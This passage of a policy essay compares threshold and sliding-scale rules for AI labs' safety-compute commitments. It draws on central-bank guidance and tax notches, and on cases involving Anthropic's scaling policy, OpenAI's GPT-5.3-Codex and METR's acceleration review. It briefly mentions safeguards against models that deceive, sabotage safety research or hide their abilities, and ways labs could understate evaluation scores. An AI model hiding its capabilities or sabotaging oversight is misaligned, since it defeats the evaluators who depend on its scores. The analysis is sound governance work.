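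The press picked up the number at once, but people understood the promise less well. *Fed ties rates to joblessness; 6.5% is target* (Appelbaum, 2012) reported in the *New York Times* that the Fed had never before publicized such a specific economic objective. The headline called 6.5 percent a target, but the Fed hoped for lower unemployment than that and had not promised to raise rates when the figure arrived. In March 2013 its chairman, Ben Bernanke, was still explaining that these were "thresholds, not triggers" (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke’s Press Conference*).

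Unemployment then fell faster than the Fed had expected. In December 2013 Bernanke said that rates would probably stay near zero "well past the time" unemployment dropped below 6.5 percent (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference*, 2013). On March 19, 2014, with unemployment at 6.7 percent, the Federal Reserve (2014) removed the 6.5 percent figure. It said it would now assess progress toward its goals using "a wide range of information" and that its policy intentions had not changed.

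Janet Yellen, Bernanke's successor, gave the reasons in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen’s Press Conference* (2014). When unemployment was well above 6.5 percent, the Fed could safely say the economy was far from full employment. As the rate approached 6.5, people wanted to know what would happen after that, which the threshold didn't specify. Yellen added that the Fed had never considered unemployment a "sufficient statistic" for the labor market, a single number that captures everything relevant. The closer the Fed came to its goal, the more indicators it wanted to consult.

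The Bank of England's version was shorter-lived. In August 2013, when British unemployment was 7.8 percent, the Bank announced that it did not intend to raise its interest rate from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. It listed three developments that would cancel this guidance, two about inflation and one about financial stability. The Bank's forecasts suggested that unemployment would take about three years to reach 7 percent. By January 2014 the published unemployment rate was already 7.1 percent, and in February the Bank replaced the threshold with broader guidance about spare capacity in the economy.

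Neither bank broke its promise, because both had promised only to keep rates low while unemployment was above the threshold. The Fed first raised rates in December 2015, long after unemployment had fallen below 6.5 percent, and the Bank of England waited until November 2017. A safety-share threshold works the other way round, because the extra duty begins when the threshold is crossed. A lab that dropped its threshold at 178 would therefore do so before it had required anything, whereas the Fed dropped its threshold after it had served most of its purpose.

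Researchers at a lab whose index is at 178 could also raise Yellen's doubts and argue, perhaps correctly, that the index misses some dangerous abilities and exaggerates others. Hardly anyone has a reason to argue this when the index is at 150, but at 178 the lab has 20,000 units of compute a quarter at stake.

### A formula that nobody had to follow

The closest thing to a sliding scale in international finance is the guide for the countercyclical capital buffer, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published in December 2010. The buffer is extra capital that banks build up during credit booms so that they can absorb losses afterwards. The guide starts from the credit gap, g, which is the ratio of private-sector credit to national income minus that ratio's long-run trend, in percentage points. As a percentage of risk-weighted assets, the suggested buffer is

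b(g) = min(2.5, max(0, 0.3125 × (g − 2)))

It is zero up to a gap of 2 points, then rises in a straight line to 2.5 percent at 10 points and stays there. A gap of 6 points gives 1.25 percent. The imaginary lab's sliding scale has the same shape.

The Committee told national authorities to treat the result as a common reference point and not to apply it mechanically, and they used that discretion freely. The Bank of England raised Britain's buffer to 1 percent in November 2017, although the country's credit gap was well below zero and the formula therefore gave a buffer of zero. Canada did the reverse, leaving its buffer at zero in years when its gap was above 10 points, and its regulator used its own separate buffer for the largest banks. Hong Kong stayed closer to the guide, at least at first. The formula gave the maximum buffer, and Hong Kong raised its buffer in yearly steps to 2.5 percent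 by January 2019.

The British decision was not obviously a mistake. The long-run trend included the credit boom before 2008, so the gap could look reassuringly low for years after the crash. Yellen made the same complaint about unemployment. This problem affects a formula more than a threshold, because a formula uses the signal's exact value across the whole range.

Still, the guide was useful to outsiders even where authorities departed from it. EU law, for instance, requires each national authority to publish the credit gap, the buffer the guide suggests, the buffer it chose and its reasons. Anyone can then see how far the authority departed from the guide and judge its explanation. A lab could likewise publish the share its formula gives next to the share it delivered, though it would then be promising to explain any difference rather than to deliver a set percentage.

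### Clarity and staying power

Clear commitments don't always last. The Fed's threshold was the clearest of the three central-bank rules, and it lasted 15 months. The Bank of England's lasted six. The Basel guide is harder to explain to a newspaper reader but has outlived both, in large part because authorities can ignore it. Three cases can't establish that formulas last longer than thresholds when both are binding, but they show that a number can be easy to announce and still be dropped before the situation it was meant for arises. Anthropic's decision to remove its binary trigger for stopping training suggests that AI developers also feel pressure to abandon clear thresholds.

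If a lab is likely to revise its rule before its score crosses the threshold, the sliding scale has an advantage unrelated to clarity. Suppose the imaginary lab's score at the start of five successive quarters is 170, 172, 174, 176 and 178, and the lab then abandons its commitment. By then, the step rule would have required it to give safety 10 percent each quarter, or 50,000 units in all. The staircase would have required 60,000 units and the sliding scale 70,000, which is 20,000 more than the step rule.

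A threshold is at least hard to abandon quietly. The first question at Yellen's press conference was why the Fed had dropped the 6.5 percent figure. One member of the Fed's committee, Narayana Kocherlakota, voted against the decision, arguing that the new wording weakened the Fed's credibility on inflation and created uncertainty about policy. A lab that reduced the slope of its formula from 1 to 0.8 would owe 26 percent instead of 30 percent at an index of 190, but it might face no questions about the change.

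## Were AI developers' thresholds clear when models reached them?

The central banks at least knew the unemployment rate, because official statisticians published it every month. AI developers have set thresholds for abilities that nobody measures so regularly, such as helping someone build a weapon. Since 2025, models have reached or come close to at least three of these thresholds: one for chemical and biological weapons, one for hacking, and one for the use of AI to speed up AI research. A safety-share threshold would raise the same problem of deciding when a model has reached it.

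### Claude Opus 4 and the "cannot rule out" rule

Anthropic keeps its if-then commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. In 2025 the policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2, which had applied to Anthropic's models until then. It included filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around a model's files. One threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons.

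When Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under ASL-2 if it found that the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, the company could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and check that the model needed nothing stronger. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the weapons threshold, so it applied ASL-3 without having established that the model had crossed it.

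According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. It thought fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early, and its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also dropped a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold because it considered the science of testing too immature to support a precise figure.

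A "cannot rule out" rule shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Suppose the imaginary lab's index can be wrong by 5 points in either direction. If the 30 percent share starts only when someone has shown that the true score is at least 180, it starts at a measured score of 185. If it starts as soon as the lab can't rule out a true score of 180, it starts at 175. If the tests get worse and the error grows to 10 points, the share starts at 190 under the first rule and 170 under the second. Worse tests therefore save the lab money under the first rule and cost it money under the second.

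This is a strength of Anthropic's rule, though it can require safeguards that a model doesn't need, as it may have with Opus 4. But Anthropic decided what "sufficiently far" meant, so if it had declared Opus 4 far enough below the threshold, outsiders could not have used the wording to prove it wrong.

Anthropic was also free to change what the threshold required. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company argued that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. That argument is reasonable, but the change meant that Opus 4 triggered a weaker security standard than the one Anthropic had promised at the start of the month.

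The safeguards had a gap from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier. Someone who correctly concluded in May 2025 that the stricter safeguards were due would therefore have been wrong to assume that they covered every use of the model.

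When Anthropic made the original decision, it couldn't put a number on how much Opus 4 could help a weapon-maker, but its rule already specified what to do in that case. A sliding scale would have required that number. It would also suit the safeguards badly, because a filter at 60 percent strength may be little use against someone who keeps trying. A research budget is easier to increase gradually.

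### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous sentence

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires major AI developers to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law defines such risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Developers choose what goes into their frameworks and can change them, but a company that breaks its own published rules can be fined.

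The first prominent accusation came within weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February. Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to classify its models' risks. At that level, the framework requires special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards.

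OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

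OpenAI and the Midas Project also disagreed about the evidence. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its experts, including an internal safety advisory group. It concluded that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on tests of completing tasks autonomously. Whether OpenAI owed the safeguards therefore depended on how the framework was read and who had the burden of proof.

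| Reading of the framework | Someone must show autonomy | OpenAI must rule autonomy out |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity risk is enough | Safeguards due | Safeguards due |
| Long-range autonomy is also necessary | Safeguards not due | Safeguards arguably due |

OpenAI's defense works only in the bottom left cell. Under a "cannot rule out" rule like Anthropic's, OpenAI would have struggled to defend itself even on its own reading.

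When Nolan's article appeared on February 10, the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The public therefore had an accusation and a denial, but no authoritative interpretation of the disputed sentence. Nolan reports that penalties could reach millions of dollars if an investigation upheld the claim.

The framework's wording was unclear about what OpenAI had to do once a model reached the "high" category. Everyone agreed that this model had reached it, since OpenAI had announced as much. The Midas Project's complaint about timing also seems fair. OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release, but it clarified the rule in a report on a particular model, when it already knew which reading would be more burdensome.

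A sliding scale would not have avoided this dispute, because a rule such as "the share rises with the cybersecurity score" would leave the same doubt about whether autonomy matters. Writing the rule in symbols might have helped, because the drafter would have had to list every variable. But a threshold can also be written in symbols. The rule "safeguards apply if cyber risk is high AND the model has long-range autonomy" would have settled the first disagreement.

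### A research threshold that kept changing

Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model would reach the lower threshold if it could fully automate entry-level research, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic (2026) announced on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for all models clearly beyond Opus 4.5.

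Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy, and the current edition has no threshold for entry-level work. The original policy was also stricter in that Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next safety level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new edition separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic also admitted that the thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected.

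The current threshold has two routes. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches it through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
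- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which squares the yearly gain because progress multiplies. In the policy's example, compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be 81-fold.

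Until April 2026, readers could also take the threshold to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic then specified that it meant the rate of progress, and called the change a minor clarification. The difference is large. If compute still grows threefold in the policy's example, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which equals three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) estimates on similar assumptions that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. She then assumes that new algorithms depend about equally on researchers' labor and on compute for experiments. On that simple model, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. A lab could therefore double its researchers' productivity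 long before it doubled the pace of progress.

In July, Anthropic revised the threshold again. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old rate as good ideas became harder to find, but AI tools keep it at the old rate. The tools have doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but under the July wording this doesn't count, because the overall pace hasn't changed. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It argued that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady pace is weak evidence of that. This argument is sensible, but Anthropic chose the harder-to-reach reading in both revisions, and it made the second one five weeks before it published its own results against the threshold.

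Anthropic published those results on August 14 in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to July 15 and also describes the July revision. Its best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart, so it relied more on trends. Anthropic concluded that early indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", as Zinner recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It was also fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025.

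### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data with unusually deep access from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and METR published two documents on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public version of the August report understated how much progress had accelerated. METR calculated from figures in the private version that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

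In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 means a yearly gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold. No existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two.

The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers the period after July. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staffing figures, surveys and internal documents, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive. METR's main measurement, which used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimated that the pace had doubled compared with March 2024 to October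 2025. In passages quoted on the blog thezvi, METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor was closer to 1.3 or 3.

The answer also depends on how one analyzes the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI assistance. If the pace has doubled, AI assistance would have added about 0.8 times the original pace, which probably satisfies a condition that requires only a "substantial" part.

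Much of the acceleration shows up in models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Such self-reports are hard to interpret, but if they are even roughly right, Anthropic would be well past the threshold under the productivity-based interpretation it rejected in April.

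Cotra, who had not worked on METR's investigation or seen the unredacted report, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra was speaking personally. The published numbers support this reading, though it is not the only plausible one. The best estimate is near 2, and the interval extends well below that. But under the policy, an "expected" doubling counts as well as an observed one. With the pace already near double and no clear bottleneck, it was becoming hard to argue that nobody should expect a doubling.

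### How Anthropic came to say it had met the threshold

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded the day METR published. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces the statement, in which McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to the policy.

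The company's formal position was changing in its stock-market filings and product documents, as Zinner's account shows:

- **October 26:** In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **November 2:** It added that this had in fact occurred before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It had not designated any current model as exceeding it.
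- **November 9:** In the system card (the safety report) for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, but that it was uncertain.
- **November 10:** It told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's whole trajectory. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone following only those pages would have missed the crossing of what may be the policy's most important threshold.

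It is also unclear what Anthropic had to do once it met the threshold. Its policy requires outside review of a risk report that is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses this threshold. If the company met the threshold because of models it hasn't built yet, it is unclear whether that requirement applies yet. Anthropic's list for this stage also includes ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of critical AI development work, which AI would check for signs of trouble. Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April. In November it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

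When the new edition appeared, thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so the whole arrangement rests on trust. Anthropic does have that power, but the outcome doesn't show the company using it to escape the threshold. Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold when it could have cited an index estimate of 1.9 and waited.

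### What the redactions hid

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The effect of the redactions differed between the three conditions for a dramatic acceleration.

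| Condition | What the public could see | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has doubled | The index estimate of 1.9 and its range | Much of the other evidence for the speed-up |
| AI is substantially responsible | METR's conclusion and summaries of surveys and interviews | METR's detailed reasons |
| Further acceleration is likely | METR's statement that it saw no significant bottlenecks | The analysis of bottlenecks and the forecasts for future models |

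An outsider could thus examine a good part of the case for the first condition but had to trust METR on the other two. METR acknowledged, in a passage included in uncutnews.ch's German repost, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal. Anthropic's decision on November 10 is even harder to check because it rests on expectations about future models, and the company has not disclosed which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when it expected that acceleration.

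McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that revealing them could give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster. That danger is real, and it would apply equally to a safety share based on the pace of progress. It is a weaker reason for withholding the results alone, because a rival could learn from a factor such as 1.97 that Anthropic is moving quickly, but not how.

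### Would a sliding scale have avoided the dispute?

This threshold had more problems than the other two. Anthropic kept rewording it, and controlled both the rule and most of the evidence about whether it had been met. The biggest problem was measurement. METR's researchers had more access than any other outsider is likely to get, and they still couldn't say confidently whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

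Suppose Anthropic had instead tied a safety share to its pace of progress, a, where 1 is the old pace and 2 is double. A step rule might require 10 percent below 2 and 30 percent from 2 upward. A sliding scale between the same levels would be

s(a) = min(30, max(10, 10 + 20 × (a − 1)))

The published estimates, which cover somewhat different periods, give these shares:

| Estimate | Pace | Step | Sliding scale |
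|---|---|---|---|
| METR's data, method giving the lowest figure | 1.1 | 10% | 12% |
| Including other labs' models | 1.4 | 10% | 18% |
| METR's main index estimate | 1.9 | 10% | 28% |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 | 10% | 29.4% |
| METR's data, method giving the highest figure | 2.9 | 30% | 30% |

Under the sliding scale, it would hardly matter whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2, because safety would have received between 29 and 30 percent either way. The step rule would have tripled safety's share at 2 but left it unchanged at 1.97. The scale would also have taken effect earlier. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report, and under the scale a speed-up of 1.5 would already have required 20 percent.

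But the choice of method still changes the answer from 12 percent to 30 percent, and a lab could argue for whichever method suited it. A formula would not have prevented the rewording either. If *a* had meant researchers' productivity, a 12-fold gain would have put the lab at its maximum share under either design, and the April clarification would then have cut that share to 28 percent under the sliding scale and 10 percent under the step rule.

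A note beside the threshold in Anthropic's policy suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding versions of the same safeguards. Such a series of steps would be a compromise between a single step and a sliding scale, and it would have given Anthropic something definite to do at 1.5.

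## Do sliding scales remove the incentive to stay just below a threshold?

A sliding scale removes most of the incentive to stay just below a threshold, but it adds a small reward for understating almost any score. With a series of steps, a developer might prefer to stop just below any one of them. Economists call a sudden jump in an obligation, like the step rule's at an index of 180, a notch. They call a sudden change in how fast an obligation rises a kink. The sliding scale has two kinks, at 170 and 190, where the imaginary lab's obligation starts and stops rising. A notch gives the lab a strong reason to stay just below it, while a kink usually gives it a much weaker one.

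### What crossing the line costs

The strength of the incentive depends on how much the lab values a better model. Suppose it would give up 4,000 units of capability research a quarter for one more index point. Crossing 180 under the step rule moves 20,000 units out of capability research. If the lab's next model scores 181, the lab gains one point, worth 4,000 units, and is 16,000 units worse off than if it had stopped just short of 180. It breaks even only at 185. In general, if the obligation jumps by J units and a point is worth v units, the lab breaks even when its model scores J / v points above the threshold.

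Under the sliding scale, each point between 170 and 190 costs 1,000 units and is worth 4,000, so the lab never gains by stopping short. The staircase reduces the incentive to stop short but doesn't remove it. Each of its steps costs 5,000 units, so a model has to land 1.25 points past a threshold to make up for that. This leaves four ranges where the lab would do better to stop just below the threshold. Together they are as wide as the step rule's single range from 180 to 185, but the most the lab can lose in any of them is 5,000 units instead of 20,000.

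| Value of an index point | Step: score at which crossing pays | Staircase: points needed past each threshold | Sliding scale: net gain per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 units | 190 | 2.5 | 1,000 units |
| 4,000 units | 185 | 1.25 | 3,000 units |
| 20,000 units | 181 | 0.25 | 19,000 units |

The sliding scale can fail this test too. A lab that valued a point at only 800 units would stop at 170 unless it could reach 195. But labs in a close race probably value a point at far more than 1,000 units, and that competition also weakens the step rule's notch. If a point is worth 20,000 units, the step rule gives the lab a reason to avoid only scores between 180 and 181.

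The notch can also make progress less gradual. A lab that would be worse off with a model between 180 and 185 may wait at 179 until it can jump straight to 186, so everyone else has to adjust to seven points of progress at once.

### Taxpayers at the cutoff

Pakistan's income tax used to have many notches, which are cutoffs where the total tax owed jumps. It charged one rate on a person's whole income and raised that rate at each cutoff, while many countries charge the higher rate only on the income above the cutoff. At 500,000 rupees, earning one more rupee raised a self-employed person's tax by 12,500 rupees. That person then had to earn more than 12,500 extra rupees to get back to the same take-home pay.

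Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, tested for what economists call bunching, which here means people stopping just below the cutoffs. They used the roughly 4 million personal income tax returns for 2006 to 2009. For each cutoff, they fitted a smooth curve to the number of taxpayers at each income, leaving out nearby incomes, and then compared the curve with the actual numbers near the cutoff.

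Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* contains a version of the study with detailed results for self-employed men. At the four cutoffs studied most closely, the number of extra taxpayers just below the cutoff was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number the curve predicted for a 500-rupee band of income. There were fewer taxpayers than predicted above each cutoff, over a range of up to about 40,000 rupees.

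Many people didn't respond, however. In a range of incomes just above each cutoff, anyone could have taken home more by working less, yet these ranges still contained 51 to 86 percent of the taxpayers that the curve predicted. Some had probably misunderstood the tax, because 15 to 30 percent of the people in these ranges had calculated a bill that didn't match their stated income. A large AI developer would be less likely to overlook 20,000 units of compute a quarter, so a lab may respond more strongly than the average taxpayer did.

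The best evidence on replacing notches with kinks comes from a 2008 reform for Pakistani wage earners, which Kleven and Waseem (2012) studied in an earlier draft, *Behavioral Responses to Notches*. The reform moved the cutoffs and let taxpayers choose between a notched schedule and one with kinks. For anyone who chose the cheaper option, each notch became a pair of kinks. Bunching disappeared at the old cutoffs, except for a small amount at 500,000 rupees, below which many wage earners also didn't have to file a return. At the new kinks, the tax on each additional rupee rose steeply, in some cases to 60 percent, but any bunching was not statistically significant.

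This supports the case for a sliding scale, although the reform was complicated and the draft has data for only one year after the reform. About 20 percent of the taxpayers who should have used the kinked schedule calculated their tax with the notched one, so some of the weak response to kinks may reflect confusion. That confusion would matter less for a lab applying a formula with four numbers.

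Kinks can also cause bunching when people can easily change the figures they report. For most of the period that Waseem studied, established Pakistani companies owed 35 percent of their profits or 0.5 percent of their sales, whichever was higher. The two amounts were equal when profits were 1.43 percent of sales, and many firms reported almost exactly that. A firm saved 35 rupees in tax for every 100 rupees it added to its reported costs, until its reported profit fell to 1.43 percent of sales and further exaggeration saved nothing. The kink hardly changed the reward for producing more, so Waseem attributes most of the bunching to evasion.

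The sliding scale has a similar kink at 170. A lab with a true score of 173 would save 1,000 units for each point it understated its score, down to 170, and nothing below that. Labs that misreport might therefore cluster at 170 instead of 179. Some honest labs might also overreact to the kink. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* finds from South African tax records that people and firms appear to treat the income at which tax begins as a notch, although it is only a kink.

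### Carmakers and borrowers

Large companies respond to notches too, and they resemble AI developers more closely than individual taxpayers do. The US gas guzzler tax is $1,000 on a car rated just below 22.5 miles per gallon and zero at 22.5, with further steps for less efficient cars. Fuel economy labels also create notches because they show whole numbers. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) examined both and found that automakers manipulated their ratings to just qualify for better treatment. Because the tax has several steps, the study also suggests that splitting one big step into several doesn't stop companies from aiming to just clear a threshold.

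Another close comparison is loan covenants, which are conditions in a loan contract, such as a minimum net worth for the borrower. If the borrower breaches one by any amount, the lender can intervene in the business by threatening to demand early repayment. *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) found that borrowers' investment fell by 13 percent after a breach.

Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, found clear evidence in a database of private loans that managers act to avoid breaching covenants, the financial limits in their loan agreements. Lenders set these limits tightly, as "trip wires", and borrowers breached them fairly often without necessarily being in financial distress. Bordeman and Demerjian (2022), in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, repeated the study and got similar results,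 although these were sensitive to how finely they grouped firms by distance from the limit. The pattern also held from 2000 to 2019, but not for the most common covenant, which limits debt relative to a measure of earnings. Companies may find some of these figures easier to adjust than others, or have more reason to adjust them.

Both studies had to estimate how close firms were to their limits. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* (2024) checked such estimates against actual figures, hand-collected from company filings, for 18,217 covenants. For the two kinds of covenant that Dichev and Skinner relied on, about nine in ten estimated breaches had not happened. The actual figures showed substantial bunching near the limits, but the estimates did not. The actual figures therefore support the conclusion that borrowers avoid breaches, and are better evidence for it than Dichev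 and Skinner had. They also cast doubt on the 13 percent fall in investment as a measure of a breach's effect, because firms far from the limit accounted for most of the decline.

The gap between estimated and actual figures also matters for AI, because an outsider who estimated a lab's score from its public models could miss that the lab was deliberately keeping its best internal model at 179, just below the threshold.

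### How a lab could stay at 179

A lab has more options than a taxpayer because it builds the model, usually runs the tests and often writes the rule. In the table, a lab that used none of these options would record a score of 183 and owe 30,000 units under the step rule or 23,000 under the sliding scale.

| What the lab does | True score of its best model | Saved per quarter, step | Saved per quarter, sliding scale |
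|---|---|---|---|
| Stops training at 179 | 179 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Trains two specialized models instead of one general model | 179 each | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Allows the model fewer attempts at each test and records 179 | 183 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Tests the model just after the quarter starts, so an old score of 178 still counts | 183 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Keeps the model for internal use, under a rule that counts only released models, and releases one at 179 | 183 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
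| Raises the step, or the whole scale, by five points | 183 | 20,000 | 5,000 |

Each of these tactics saves the lab four or five times as much under the step rule as under the sliding scale. Either design can block some of them by counting unreleased models, fixing the testing method in advance, and requiring a test before the lab first uses a model in its own research. Splitting a model is harder to prevent, because developers have good reasons to build specialized models and separate scores may understate what the models can do together. A rule could require the lab to test them as a combined system.

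Redefining the threshold is the easiest option, since the lab doesn't have to change a model or a test. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell such a change from a sensible correction, as with Anthropic's revisions to its research threshold.

### Restraint or misreporting?

Only a lab that stops training at 179 has clearly limited what its models can do. If 180 marked a real danger, such as the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon, labs stopping just below it would be the intended result, and replacing the step with a smooth formula would remove a useful deterrent.

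The argument is weaker for a safety share, because its threshold doesn't mark any such danger. A lab that stops at 179 also keeps 90 percent of its research compute for work other than safety, which it can use to prepare the jump to 186. The pause could still be valuable if outsiders used it to improve their defenses, but a regulator who wanted a pause would do better to ask for one directly.

An outside measurement can help distinguish restraint from misreporting. Kleven and Waseem compared the taxable income of Pakistani wage earners with the wages their employers reported separately, which the workers couldn't easily falsify. Bunching in the employers' figures was about two-thirds as large as bunching in taxable income, so Kleven and Waseem concluded that about two-thirds of the response was real. An assessor could check a lab's result in a similar way by testing the model itself. If the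 lab records 179 and the assessor also gets 179, the lab has probably stopped there. If the assessor gets 183, the lab has either tested the model badly or misreported the result. This works only if the assessor can test unreleased models.

There are too few frontier labs for outsiders to look for bunching the way tax researchers do. One model at 179 may be a coincidence, but it would be much harder to find an innocent explanation if a lab had three models in a row at 178.8, 179.3 and 179.6 while rival labs moved well past 180.

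### Small lies at every score

The sliding scale also rewards a lab for understating its score, because a slightly lower score saves it something almost everywhere on the scale. Suppose a lab reports one point less than its true score. Under the step rule, this saves 20,000 units if the true score is between 180 and 181, and nothing otherwise. Under the sliding scale, it saves 1,000 units at any true score from 171 to 190. If the lab did this for 20 quarters, with true scores spread evenly from 170 to 190, it would save about 20,000 units in total under either rule.

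Under the step rule, the whole saving from understating a score comes in one quarter, and an auditor can guess which one. A reported score of 179.5 deserves a close look, while one of 174 hardly matters. Under the sliding scale, the auditor has to take the same care every quarter, and a one-point understatement is hard to tell from ordinary test error.

But a deliberate lie carries risks that don't shrink with its size, because somebody has to alter the result and a colleague may report it. If the lab considers that risk equivalent to losing 5,000 units, a one-point lie isn't worth telling under the sliding scale, but a lab just above 180 under the step rule would still gain a net 15,000 units by lying. The sliding scale will probably produce fewer outright lies and more convenient choices, such as reporting the lower of two test runs. Those choices are a smaller problem than hiding a whole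 step, provided the rule limits them by fixing the number of runs and averaging the results.

### Can a lab use three times as much safety compute?

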